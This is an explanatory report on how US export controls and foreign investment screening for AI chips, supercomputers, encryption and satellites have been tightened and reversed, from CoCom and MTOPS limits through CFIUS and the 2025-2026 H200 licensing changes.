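# Reversals in export controls and investment restrictions on AI chips, computing power and AI firms

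## How export and investment controls work, and how they are reversed

Export controls are a government's rules on which goods, software and technical knowledge may go abroad, and to whom. Investment controls let a government block a foreign buyer from acquiring a domestic company, or stop its own investors from funding certain firms abroad. Over the past decade the United States has applied both to the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI), the data centres that rent out computing power, and the companies involved. China, the main target, has its own rules on what its companies may buy and sell. Both governments have tightened their controls, loosened them and tightened them again, sometimes within months.

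The H200, an AI processor made by the American company Nvidia, is a recent case. Until late 2025, American rules all but barred its sale to China. On 8 December 2025, President Donald Trump announced that he would allow it in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government, according to the legal publisher JD Supra, and a new licensing rule followed in January. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the shipments had stopped. She did not say why, or for how long. American permission was still in place at the time, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). Beijing had meanwhile restricted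 imports of the chip, so the American rule alone did not determine whether H200s reached China.

### Three kinds of control

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of commercial goods that also have military uses. Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), determine which items need an export licence, which is government permission to send an item to a given buyer or country. The legal basis for these controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Most goods need no licence for most destinations.

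Inbound screening is government review of foreign purchases of domestic companies or stakes in them. The American reviewer is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that the Treasury has chaired since 1975. Without this review, a foreign company that could not import a chip design might buy the company that designed the chip.

Outbound investment rules limit what a country's own investors may fund abroad. An American fund that backs a Chinese chip start-up exports no goods, but it brings money, contacts and management advice. The Treasury programme that took effect in January 2025 covers semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. It has no equivalent of the export licence, so investors must work out for themselves whether a deal is prohibited, must be reported to the Treasury within 30 days of completion, or is unrestricted.

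### How the rules measure a chip

An exporter has to know whether its chip is on the control list, and for AI chips that is a matter of arithmetic. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP). The formula appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all the processing units on the chip.

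MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. By industry convention it counts as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The data sheet usually lists 2 × MacTOPS as the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second (TOPS, or TFLOPS for calculations with decimals). The bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, and multiplying by bit length makes the speeds comparable. For example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 TOPS at 8 bits or with 300 TFLOPS at 16 bits. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

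Data sheets often list two speeds, and the higher one assumes sparsity, a technique that skips over zeros in the data. The rule uses the lower, "dense" speed. For its A100 chip, launched in 2020, Nvidia lists 312 TFLOPS at 16 bits without sparsity and 624 with it. The TPP is therefore 312 × 16 = 4,992. The dense 8-bit speed of 624 TOPS gives the same result (624 × 8). Using the sparse figure by mistake would give 9,984.

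A second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the "applicable die area". A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. This measure covers small chips that each fall below a TPP limit but together could do the work of chips above it. Only logic dies with modern, non-planar transistors count towards the area, so a designer cannot lower a chip's performance density by adding older silicon.

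| Chip | Dense speed at 16 bits (TFLOPS) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 |
| H100 and H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 |

The H20 is a slower chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Its speed and the die areas given here are commonly published values. The speed given for the H100 and H200 is half the widely quoted 1,979 TFLOPS, because that figure assumes sparsity.

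The stricter of the two control categories covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The A100 narrowly exceeds both the 4,800 TPP limit and the 5.92 density limit, while the H100 and H200 far exceed them. The lower category covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. The H20 is 32 points below the 2,400 TPP limit and about 0.3 below the 3.2 density limit, so Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence until the US government intervened separately in April 2025.

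### A chip sale, from order to shipment

Suppose a Chinese internet company orders several thousand H200s. The chip is on the control list, so the next step is to establish where it is going. The EAR group countries by type of concern. Group D:1 covers national security, D:4 missile technology, and D:5 countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba (Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing*, 2026). Hong Kong counts as part of China, while the chip rules list Macau separately. An address in a friendlier country does not help the buyer much, because the rules also depend on where a company and its ultimate parent are headquartered.

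The seller then checks whether the buyer is on the Entity List. Exports to the foreign companies and bodies on this BIS list need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. A committee of several departments decides who is listed. Under the EAR, the committee can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

American export controls can apply to Nvidia's H200 even though a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures it. Under foreign direct product rules, the controls extend to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) describes several such rules, each covering a specific combination of items, destinations, buyers or uses. Some work through the Entity List, where a numbered footnote beside a company's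 name can bring foreign-made goods under American control when that company is involved in the deal.

Nvidia now has to apply for a licence, and its chances of getting one depend on the licensing policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless there are exceptional reasons to grant it, while under case-by-case review they judge each application on its facts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau. The agency expected this to bring about 100 more applications a year, since companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

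A 1995 executive order requires BIS to refer applications to the Defense, State and Energy departments, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. If the agencies disagree, the case moves up through committees and can end with the President. The process is supposed to take no more than 90 days, although some delays do not count toward that limit.

To get a licence to export H200 chips to China, the exporter must certify, among other things, that the sale will not make American customers wait longer and that the buyer screens remote users. The easier licensing policy applies only to exports from the United States, so chips from Taiwan must go there first. They incur a 25 per cent import tariff, and an independent laboratory tests a sample from each batch. China can still hold up the delivery. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* points out that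 China can approve imports selectively or tie them to purchases of Chinese chips.

### A company purchase

If a Chinese group wanted to buy an American designer of AI chips instead, the case would go to CFIUS. Many filings are voluntary, but the committee can review an unfiled deal after it has closed, and the President can order the buyer to sell. Some filings are compulsory, in particular where the target has technology that would need an export licence to go to the buyer's country. A change to the export list can therefore change which investments must be filed.

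The committee has 45 days for a first review and may take another 45 for an investigation, with 15 more in extraordinary circumstances. Most cases end without a formal ban. The committee may clear the deal or agree on conditions with the parties, such as keeping foreign staff away from certain data or leaving a sensitive unit out of the sale. If the risk remains, the President has 15 days to decide whether to block the transaction, but buyers often withdraw before the decision.

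A government can change its mind about future chip exports much more easily than about an acquisition it has already cleared. A chip licence covers particular shipments, so the seller may need a new one for the next order. A cleared acquisition normally stays cleared unless the parties gave false information or break the conditions.

### Changing course without repeal

A government can usually reverse a control without repealing it. It has at least six other ways to do so, and most of them can also tighten a control.

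BIS can move a threshold by amending the control list, as it did in 2023 when it redrew the limits for AI chips. The new threshold is public, so chip designers may design chips that fall just below it. Even if a threshold stays the same, it covers more chips over time as new ones get faster.

A new licensing policy, such as the January 2026 rule, leaves the chip on the control list and changes only how officials treat export applications. In the announcement of that rule, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology, while protecting national security". The government can still refuse any single sale, and it can restore the presumption of denial with another rule.

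BIS can also act without changing the published rules, by granting or refusing individual licences or leaving applications waiting. It can also notify a company that a particular item now needs a licence because of the risk of a forbidden use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes this power for sales to data centres. According to Becher's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*, Nvidia said in July 2025 that it could resume H20 exports, which the government had halted three months earlier, on assurances that licences would be granted. This method is the hardest to follow from outside because the law treats licence applications as confidential, and the public often learns of decisions from the companies or the press.

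Suspensions and end dates put a time limit on a change. One amendment in the chip rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) took effect on 17 November 2023 and was due to expire on 1 January 2026. In November 2025, BIS suspended for one year a rule that had extended the Entity List to subsidiaries of listed companies. A suspension suits a trade negotiation because the control returns on a known date unless someone acts to stop it, but businesses cannot plan much beyond that date.

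Exemptions take some buyers or uses out of a rule and leave the rest of it in place. In November 2026 BIS extended licence requirements for advanced chips to five more countries, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but exempted sales there to qualifying companies with American headquarters, subject to reporting. Under investment law, CFIUS also excuses certain investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom from compulsory filing.

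Finally, an agency can announce that it will not enforce a rule. BIS did so in May 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that the outgoing Biden administration had issued that January. BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it was unclear in the meantime which parts of the rule were still valid. An announcement can give companies relief within a day, but the rule stays in the regulations, and companies have to trust that the agency will not enforce it.

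### Why an agency can act faster than a legislature

BIS can use all six of these means itself, but in practice it takes direction from the White House and sometimes from other departments. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council, the President's security staff, wrote and directed the bureau's November 2026 rule. The Treasury writes the detailed rules for CFIUS and outbound investment. The President can instruct any of these bodies and makes the final decision on a foreign takeover.

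Export controls can change quickly because the Export Control Reform Act exempts them from the usual steps for making rules. American agencies must normally publish a draft rule, invite comments and then wait before a final rule takes effect. The Act also exempts export controls from most of the ordinary grounds for a challenge in court. The H200 rule took effect the day it was published, 38 days after Trump's announcement. The November 2026 rule was in force four days after BIS announced it, with 60 days for comments afterwards.

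A bill has to pass both chambers of Congress and then needs the President's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. The limits of an agency's power are not always clear. The November 2026 rule restricts remote access, which means using chips over a network without importing them. BIS had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, and it had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. It then issued the rule while that bill was still before Congress, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If the courts or a later administration take the narrower view of BIS's powers, the restriction will be easier to undo than a statute would have been.

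Congress can also try to take the choice away from the agency. The AI Overwatch Act, which a House committee passed in January 2026, would write a licence requirement for advanced chips into law and ban sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for two years. Becher notes that the bill still had to pass the full House and Senate and be signed by the President, whose policy it would restrict.

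## Controls on powerful computers from the Cold War to 2006

Congress and the White House had a similar dispute in the late 1990s over exports of powerful computers. American companies needed a licence to sell computers above a set speed to about 50 countries, including China and Russia. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, and the government raised the limit six times between 1996 and 2002. The agency in charge was the Bureau of Export Administration, which became the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in 2002.

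### CoCom

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The committee began work in Paris in 1950. In its last years, its 17 members were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. CoCom had no founding treaty. Its members agreed on lists of goods to keep from communist countries, and each government enforced the lists under its own laws. One list covered weapons, another nuclear goods, and a third industrial goods with military uses, including computers.

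A West German company that wanted to sell a computer to Hungary applied to its own government. The government could approve the sale of a fairly slow machine itself, but had to submit the sale of a faster one to the committee, where any member could block it. The United States usually wanted stricter controls than the Europeans did, and it could use its veto to stop their exports. Every member also had to agree to any change in the lists, so a limit could stay in place long after the technology had advanced.

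The controls loosened after the Soviet Union collapsed. In February 1994, after CoCom changed its list, the United States let companies ship computers of up to 260 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) to most countries without an individual licence (Federal Register, 1994). CoCom closed on 31 March that year. Thirty-three countries approved its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, in July 1996, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of the Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Items Revisions* (2002). Russia was one of the 33. Wassenaar's members also agree on control lists by consensus, but they cannot veto each other's sales.

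### How MTOPS worked

The official name for a computer's score in MTOPS was composite theoretical performance. For a single processor, the formula was:

MTOPS = R × (1/3 + word length / 96)

R is the processor's speed in millions of operations per second, and the word length is the size in bits of the numbers it handles. A 64-bit processor was counted at its full speed and a 32-bit one at two-thirds. If several processors shared a memory, the first counted in full and each of the others at 75 per cent. Eight processors of 4,000 MTOPS each therefore came to 4,000 × (1 + 7 × 0.75) = 25,000 MTOPS.

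Like the TPP formula for today's AI chips, this formula gave a theoretical peak performance. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, noted in its September 1998 report *Export Controls* that the score did not show how fast a machine would run any particular program.

### From 1,500 to 190,000 MTOPS

President Bill Clinton announced a new system for computer exports on 6 October 1995, while CoCom's former members were still negotiating its replacement. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) put it into effect the following January and sorted the world into four tiers. Companies could sell any computer to tier 1, which included Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia. Tier 2 covered most of Latin America, South Korea, South-East Asia and parts of Central Europe. China, Russia, India, Pakistan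 and the Middle East were in tier 3, where the limit depended on whether the buyer was civilian or military. Tier 4 covered countries the United States accused of supporting terrorism, such as Iran and North Korea, and the government allowed almost no sales there.

The table gives the speeds, in MTOPS, above which an exporter needed a licence.

| Rule published | Tier 2 | Tier 3, civilian buyers | Tier 3, military buyers |
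|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January 1996 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 August 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 | 6,500 (from 23 January 2000) |
| 10 March 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 | 12,500 (from 14 August 2000) |
| 13 October 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| 19 January 2001 | No limit | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| 8 March 2002 | No limit | 190,000 | 190,000 |

Tier 3 buyers who worked on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or on missiles still needed a licence below these limits.

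In 1996 the Bureau of Export Administration expected its limits to last 18 to 24 months, but it did not change them for three and a half years. It then revised them more often. The bureau's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) also moved Brazil, Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic to tier 1, and the bureau already expected to raise the tier 2 limit again within months. By the time of the March 2000 increase, Clinton had committed the government to a review every six months, according to the Federal Register (2000). The bureau's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) carried out an increase he had announced on 3 August and ended the distinction between civilian and military buyers.

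The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) tripled the tier 3 limit and merged tier 2 into tier 1. It appeared the day before Clinton left office. His Republican successor, George W. Bush, continued to loosen the controls. On 2 January 2002 he announced the rise to 190,000 MTOPS, which the Federal Register (2002) published in March.

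The limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 rose 27-fold in about six years, doubling every 15 months on average. Most of the increase came in the last 31 months, when the limit went from 12,300 to 190,000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) put the total rise since 1993 at nearly a thousandfold, including an earlier revision that had brought the limit to 1,500.

### The case for raising the limit, and GAO's objections

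Officials argued that they could not control a product that anyone could buy. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) describes how they chose a limit of 28,000 MTOPS. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, and computer makers expected eight-processor machines of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year, so the administration set the limit just above that figure. In February 2000, GAO had told Congress that it could not assess an earlier increase because no law or regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable", the terms officials had used to explain it.

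Officials also said that foreign companies would make the sales if American ones could not. GAO looked for evidence of this in 1998 and found little. Foreign manufacturers offered limited competition, and American ones reported losing no sales to them in tier 3 countries, according to a summary of GAO's testimony, *Export Controls*. China, Russia and India built their own computers, but GAO believed their capabilities were limited.

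For the 2002 increase, the administration told Congress that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, running at close to 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available in early 2002, and it named ten manufacturers. GAO checked the forecast for each company and found in May 2002 that only Unisys was making such a server. Some of the others planned to follow in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to. The Commerce Department had relied on information from the industry, whose lobby group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, had asked for the change. The department did not formally study foreign supply, and senior officials told GAO that they lacked the resources to do so.

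Demand for such machines was also small. In 2001 the department received 16 licence applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15, including six for China. Japan, the other main exporter, sold none to China, Russia or India that year. Licensing therefore blocked very few sales of these computers, which weakens the claim that American companies urgently needed relief.

Clusters were a better argument for raising the limit. A cluster links many cheap computers to work on one problem, and none of them needs a licence if each is slow enough. By early 2000 engineers had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts on general sale, when the tier 3 limit was 20,000 or less. One of the clusters GAO pictured was at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, warned that ignoring clusters "leads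 to a false sense of security". GAO concluded that controls on single machines could not keep this much computing power from other countries.

In its 2002 report, however, GAO objected that a higher limit would give countries machines they had trouble building themselves. The two positions are compatible because clusters were harder to run than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. An October 2001 Defense Department analysis found that a cluster did not match a single powerful computer. The State Department disagreed and told GAO that clusters had made effective control impossible.

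The administration did little to establish how the faster computers would help a foreign army. A study for the Defense and Commerce departments had listed 172 military uses that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but Clinton's August 2000 report to Congress covered only 22 of them. By 2002, computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98 per cent of the Defense Department's needs. The government's nuclear weapons agency had also concluded by then that even 10,000 MTOPS would be of significant use to Chinese weapons designers. Defense officials told GAO that they had based the 190,000 MTOPS limit on the market and on what they thought they could control.

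GAO showed that officials had not done the analysis the law required, but it did not show that exported computers had improved any country's weapons. The researchers who listed the 172 uses had asked American security agencies which countries could make good use of such machines, and received few answers.

### Congress intervenes

The 1996 system left exporters to decide whether a tier 3 buyer was civilian or military. This was hard to tell, particularly in China, according to another summary of GAO's *Export Controls*. Then news broke that Silicon Graphics, an American computer maker, had sold machines without a licence to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Congress responded in the National Defense Authorization Act for 1998, which Clinton signed in November 1997.

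The act required exporters to notify the government before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, even for civilian sales that needed no licence. The Bureau of Export Administration passed each notice to the Defense, Energy and State departments within 24 hours. If any of them objected in writing within ten days of the notice being registered, the exporter had to apply for a licence. Otherwise the sale could go ahead on the eleventh day. According to GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*, exporters gave notice of 938 proposed sales, and the government let most proceed without a licence.

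Officials also had to check on computers after delivery. They had completed 104 of the 390 checks required for exports in the 1998 financial year. The results were all favourable, although a visit could confirm a computer's location more easily than its use. In China, the government decided when American inspectors could visit, and by January 2002 more than 700 checks were outstanding.

The act let the President raise the notice level only 180 days after reporting to Congress on foreign availability, military uses and the effect on national security. The 1999 increase therefore came in two stages. The licence limit for civilian buyers rose at once, but exporters still had to give notice of sales above 2,000 MTOPS until 23 January 2000. Clinton announced the next increase on 1 February.

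A second challenge came from a House committee led by Christopher Cox, a California Republican. In a public report released on 25 May 1999, the committee accused China of stealing American nuclear weapons secrets and warned that American computers could help it design weapons. The committee wanted China to accept unannounced inspections by the end of September, and proposed lowering the performance limit if China refused. In December, scholars at Stanford University, including the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, replied that the report contained factual errors and claims without adequate evidence.

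The Cox report did not stop the increases. Clinton announced the first of them on 1 July 1999, five weeks after the report came out. Congress ordered the government to review computer exports to China every year until 2004, but in 2002 GAO found that the Defense Department had not completed the required studies. The waiting period also shrank to 60 days. From 20 March 2001 the notice level was the same as the licence limit, so exporters no longer had to give notice of any sale that did not need a licence, although the procedure was still law. That same month, a GAO official told senators that the Clinton administration had not properly considered the security risks of its increases, according to The Register (2001).

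The United States had raised its limit to 190,000 MTOPS without the agreement of the other Wassenaar members, whose limit was 28,000. American companies could therefore export some computers without a licence when their foreign competitors needed one. State Department officials feared that acting alone would make later agreements harder to reach, but the other members adopted the American figure in December 2002. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) describes how the United States wrote the agreed figure into its rules a year later.

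### Why a new formula replaced MTOPS

By 2000, officials and computer makers agreed that MTOPS was out of date. The score depended almost entirely on a processor's clock rate and ignored how quickly data moved between the processor, the memory and the rest of the machine. An expert group that met under the Defense Department in 1997 had found that real performance could differ from the calculated score by a factor of two. GAO called for a new measure, but the search took years.

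Wassenaar's members agreed on one in December 2005, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) brought it into American rules the following April. Adjusted peak performance adds up, over all the processors in a computer:

W × R

R is the processor's peak speed, in trillions of calculations per second (teraflops), on decimals of at least 64 bits. W is a weight: 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. Vector processors apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, and manufacturers used them mainly in specialised supercomputers. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, which a machine with vector processors reached at 0.83 teraflops and one with other processors at 2.5.

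GAO's *Export Controls and High Performance Computers* reports that President Bush told Congress in February 2006 that he wanted to separate special-order supercomputers from readily available commercial systems. The weights served that purpose. The formula was also easier to calculate than the old one, but it did not solve the problem of clusters because it did not add up the performance of computers joined by an ordinary local network.

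Governments have kept raising this limit too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary* describes an increase that the President still had to report to Congress, in June 2016, under the 1998 act. Adjusted peak performance is a poor measure of AI chips, which mostly compute with numbers much shorter than 64 bits.

### Encryption and satellites

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in a key's length doubles the number of possible keys. In the early 1990s the State Department licensed exports of strong encryption as it did weapons, though it let companies export mass-market programs with keys of up to 40 bits after a short review. In November 1996 President Clinton transferred control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department. For two years, companies could also export 56-bit products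 if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover the keys.

A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key, but in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke a 56-bit key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The government dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products at the end of that year. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the restrictions on encryption source code violated free speech, but it later withdrew the ruling so that it could rehear the case. From January 2000, companies could sell encryption of any strength to most private buyers abroad after a single technical review, and in October the government eased the rules further for exports to the European Union and eight other countries.

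Controls on commercial communications satellites, by contrast, became stricter. In 1996 Clinton moved the last of these satellites from the State Department's munitions list to the more lenient Commerce list. That February, a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed just after launch. The satellite's manufacturer, Space Systems/Loral, took part in a review of the accident, and critics said the company's advice had helped China improve its missiles. Congress ordered all such satellites back onto the munitions list from 15 March 1999.

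European manufacturers then began to sell satellites without American parts, which China could launch. American companies blamed the munitions rules for lost business, though a weak satellite market after 2000 makes the size of the effect hard to establish. The President could not change the rules himself, because Congress had written the satellites' status into law. The Defense and State departments concluded in 2012 that most communications satellites could safely leave the munitions list. In January 2013, Congress gave the President the authority to move them but kept the ban on exporting them to China. Most left the list in November 2014.

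### How the limits aged

Ordinary computers keep getting faster, so officials have to forecast the market to set the speed above which computers need an export licence, if the limit is to cover only rare machines. Much of their information comes from companies that want a higher limit. Their forecast in 2002 was too high, but if they had left the limit unchanged, they would have had to license machines on general sale, and any buyer they refused could have obtained a cluster instead.

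Faster computers made encryption products below the export limit less useful. A 40-bit program was still legal to export in 1999, but a bank could no longer trust it, and foreign suppliers offered stronger ones. The limit cost American companies more each year, even though the rule did not become stricter.

Unlike the computer controls, the satellite rule had no numerical limit that technology could overtake. It became outdated because foreign manufacturers learned to build satellites without American parts, and because Congress had taken away the President's power to respond. The government raised the tier 3 limit for computers twice in 2000 alone, while satellites stayed on the munitions list for more than 15 years.

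## Foreign investment rules open up, 1970s to 2007

While the United States was loosening its limits on computer exports, many governments were also making it easier for foreigners to buy their companies. Governments had been more suspicious of foreign investors in the early 1970s. American companies controlled much of Canadian industry, and from 1973 the oil-exporting countries had huge sums to invest abroad. Canada passed a law to screen foreign investors, and the United States set up a committee to monitor them.

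### Canada's review agency and the first CFIUS

Canada passed the Foreign Investment Review Act in 1973, after a government study, the Gray Report, and several prominent takeovers. Pierre Trudeau's government had first proposed to review only takeovers. But it lacked a majority in Parliament and needed the votes of the New Democratic Party, which insisted on covering new businesses too, according to Arnett (1985) in *From FIRA to Investment Canada*. The agency started reviewing takeovers in April 1974 and new businesses in October 1975 (The Canadian Encyclopedia, *Foreign Investment Review Agency*).

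A foreign investor had to show that its plan was likely to bring "significant benefit to Canada". Officials applied an economic test, looking at jobs, productivity, technology and the role of Canadians in management. The test covered almost every takeover, exempting only purchases in which the buyer was already in a related business and the target had assets of no more than C$250,000 and revenues of no more than C$3 million.

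President Gerald Ford created CFIUS, the American committee that reviews foreign investment, by executive order on 7 May 1975. Members of Congress feared that OPEC, the oil exporters' group, was buying American shares and bonds for political reasons. According to a Treasury memorandum cited in *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (Jackson, 2020), the committee was meant to "dissuade Congress from enacting new restrictions". *Executive Order 11858* (1975, National Archives text) made it responsible for studying trends, advising on consultations with foreign governments, reviewing investments with major implications for the national interest and considering new laws. The committee could not block a purchase, and it met only ten times between 1975 and 1980.

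The Defense Department found ways to influence deals anyway. When a Japanese company tried to buy an American maker of specialty steel in 1983, the department classified the metals as secret, and the buyer withdrew. Two years later another Japanese company was allowed to buy a maker of military ball bearings after agreeing to keep production in the United States.

### Canada reopens, and governments compete for capital

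Canada replaced its foreign investment law in June 1985. Arnett, who had advised the government on the new law, gives three reasons. A deep recession in 1981 and 1982 had made jobs more important than ownership. The United States had also complained to GATT, then the world trade body, about the promises Canada sought from investors. In 1983 GATT confirmed that promises to buy Canadian goods broke its rules because they put imports at a disadvantage. In September 1984 Brian Mulroney's Progressive Conservatives won an election after campaigning to dismantle the review system. Mulroney told a New York audience that December that Canada was "open for business again".

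The Investment Canada Act required only a "net benefit". The government reviewed direct takeovers of companies with assets of at least C$5 million, and indirect takeovers, in which the investor bought a foreign parent, of companies with at least C$50 million. Investors who started a new business only had to notify the government, unless the cabinet decided that the business affected Canada's culture or national identity. Officials expected to review about 90 per cent fewer investments, although the large deals still subject to review made up a much larger share of the total value.

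The new law also changed which companies counted as foreign. Suppose a Canadian owned 51 per cent of a private company and an American owned 49 per cent, and they had agreed in detail how to run it. The 1973 law treated the company as foreign because the American belonged to the group that controlled it, but the 1985 law treated it as Canadian because a Canadian held most of the votes.

Pauwels argues in *FIRA* that both governments acted mainly to win votes. Economic nationalism was popular in 1973, but by 1984 voters worried more about unemployment. This account is compatible with Arnett's, except that the American complaint put pressure on Canada regardless of what its voters wanted.

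Other governments were opening up too. China, which had been closed to foreign companies, began allowing joint ventures with them in 1979. Many countries signed bilateral investment treaties, in which each country promises to treat the other's investors fairly and to compensate them for any property it seizes. There were 385 such treaties at the end of 1989 and 1,857 ten years later. Most protected only investments that a country had already let in, so governments could still refuse new ones.

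Privatisation put many state-owned companies on the market. Some governments kept a "golden share" with special voting rights, and they sometimes objected to buyers. After Britain sold its last shares in the oil company BP in 1987, Kuwait's state investment office built up a stake of nearly 22 per cent. The British government ordered it to cut the stake to 9.9 per cent.

Bauerle Danzman and Meunier write in *The Big Screen* that countries competed for foreign investment because it brought jobs and technical knowledge. They cite an estimate that about 70 per cent of countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, screened foreign investment in the late 1980s, but fewer than one in six did in 2017. Most countries also relaxed their limits on how much of a company foreigners could own, though poorer countries did so more slowly.

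The opening had limits even in the countries that promoted it. Canada, Australia and the United States all kept some form of screening. Canada excluded its decisions under the Investment Canada Act from the dispute procedure of the North American Free Trade Agreement, which took effect in 1994. American law still restricted foreign ownership in shipping, aviation, banking and power.

### Fujitsu's bid for Fairchild

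Fairchild Semiconductor, a California company, developed the first practical integrated circuit and was the world's top chipmaker in 1966. Twenty years later it was losing money, and its French-controlled owner, the oil services company Schlumberger, was growing impatient. Fairchild's managers looked for a buyer in Japan. On 23 October 1986 the computer maker Fujitsu announced that it would buy 80 per cent of the company for an estimated $200 million.

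American chipmakers were then losing the market for memory chips to Japanese companies, which they accused of selling below cost. The Los Angeles Times' *The Fairchild Deal* (1987) describes the argument inside the Reagan administration. Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige and the trade negotiators wanted to stop the sale, while the Treasury, the State Department and the White House economists defended open investment. The Defense Department was split. Stephen Bryen, a senior official, feared that the United States would lose its chip industry, but his colleague Richard Armitage expected Fujitsu to give Fairchild technology that the American military could use.

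The opponents' most specific worry was about Cray, the leading maker of supercomputers. Cray bought a very fast type of chip from both Fairchild and Fujitsu, and Fujitsu also made supercomputers. The National Security Agency, which relied on Cray's machines, feared that Fujitsu might withhold its best chips from Cray. Other arguments were weaker. Fairchild made 35 to 45 per cent of its sales to defence contractors, but it was not the only supplier for any of them, and no one had opposed Schlumberger's purchase of Fairchild in 1979.

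Pentagon lawyers looked for a legal way to block the sale and found none. The antitrust case was also weak, but the review gave opponents time. In mid-December, when the review deadline arrived, the Justice Department asked the companies for data that would take months to assemble. A department official denied that the aim was to delay the sale. One opponent told the newspaper that his side had done everything it legally could to slow the process.

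CFIUS had never opposed an investment. Its senior members met on 19 February 1987, failed to agree and passed the case to a Cabinet committee without a recommendation. In March Baldrige publicly attacked the deal, and Fujitsu withdrew on the 16th. A Schlumberger spokesman said the government had no legal means of opposing the sale and that the reasons were political (Los Angeles Times, *Deal to Sell Fairchild Semiconductor to Fujitsu Canceled*, 1987). National Semiconductor, an American rival, then bought Fairchild for $122 million (Los Angeles Times, *National Gets OK to Buy Fairchild*). Fujitsu's offer had valued the whole company at about twice that.

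### Exon-Florio and the 1992 amendment

A buyer more determined than Fujitsu could have completed the Fairchild purchase. Senator James Exon of Nebraska, who had written to officials about the sale, and Representative James Florio of New Jersey wanted the President to have the power to block such purchases. The first draft of their amendment to a trade bill covered threats to "national security and essential commerce". The Reagan administration objected that including "essential commerce" would turn a defence power into an economic one, and partly for this reason, Reagan vetoed the first version of the bill. Congress removed the phrase, and Reagan signed the bill in August 1988. The law did not define national security.

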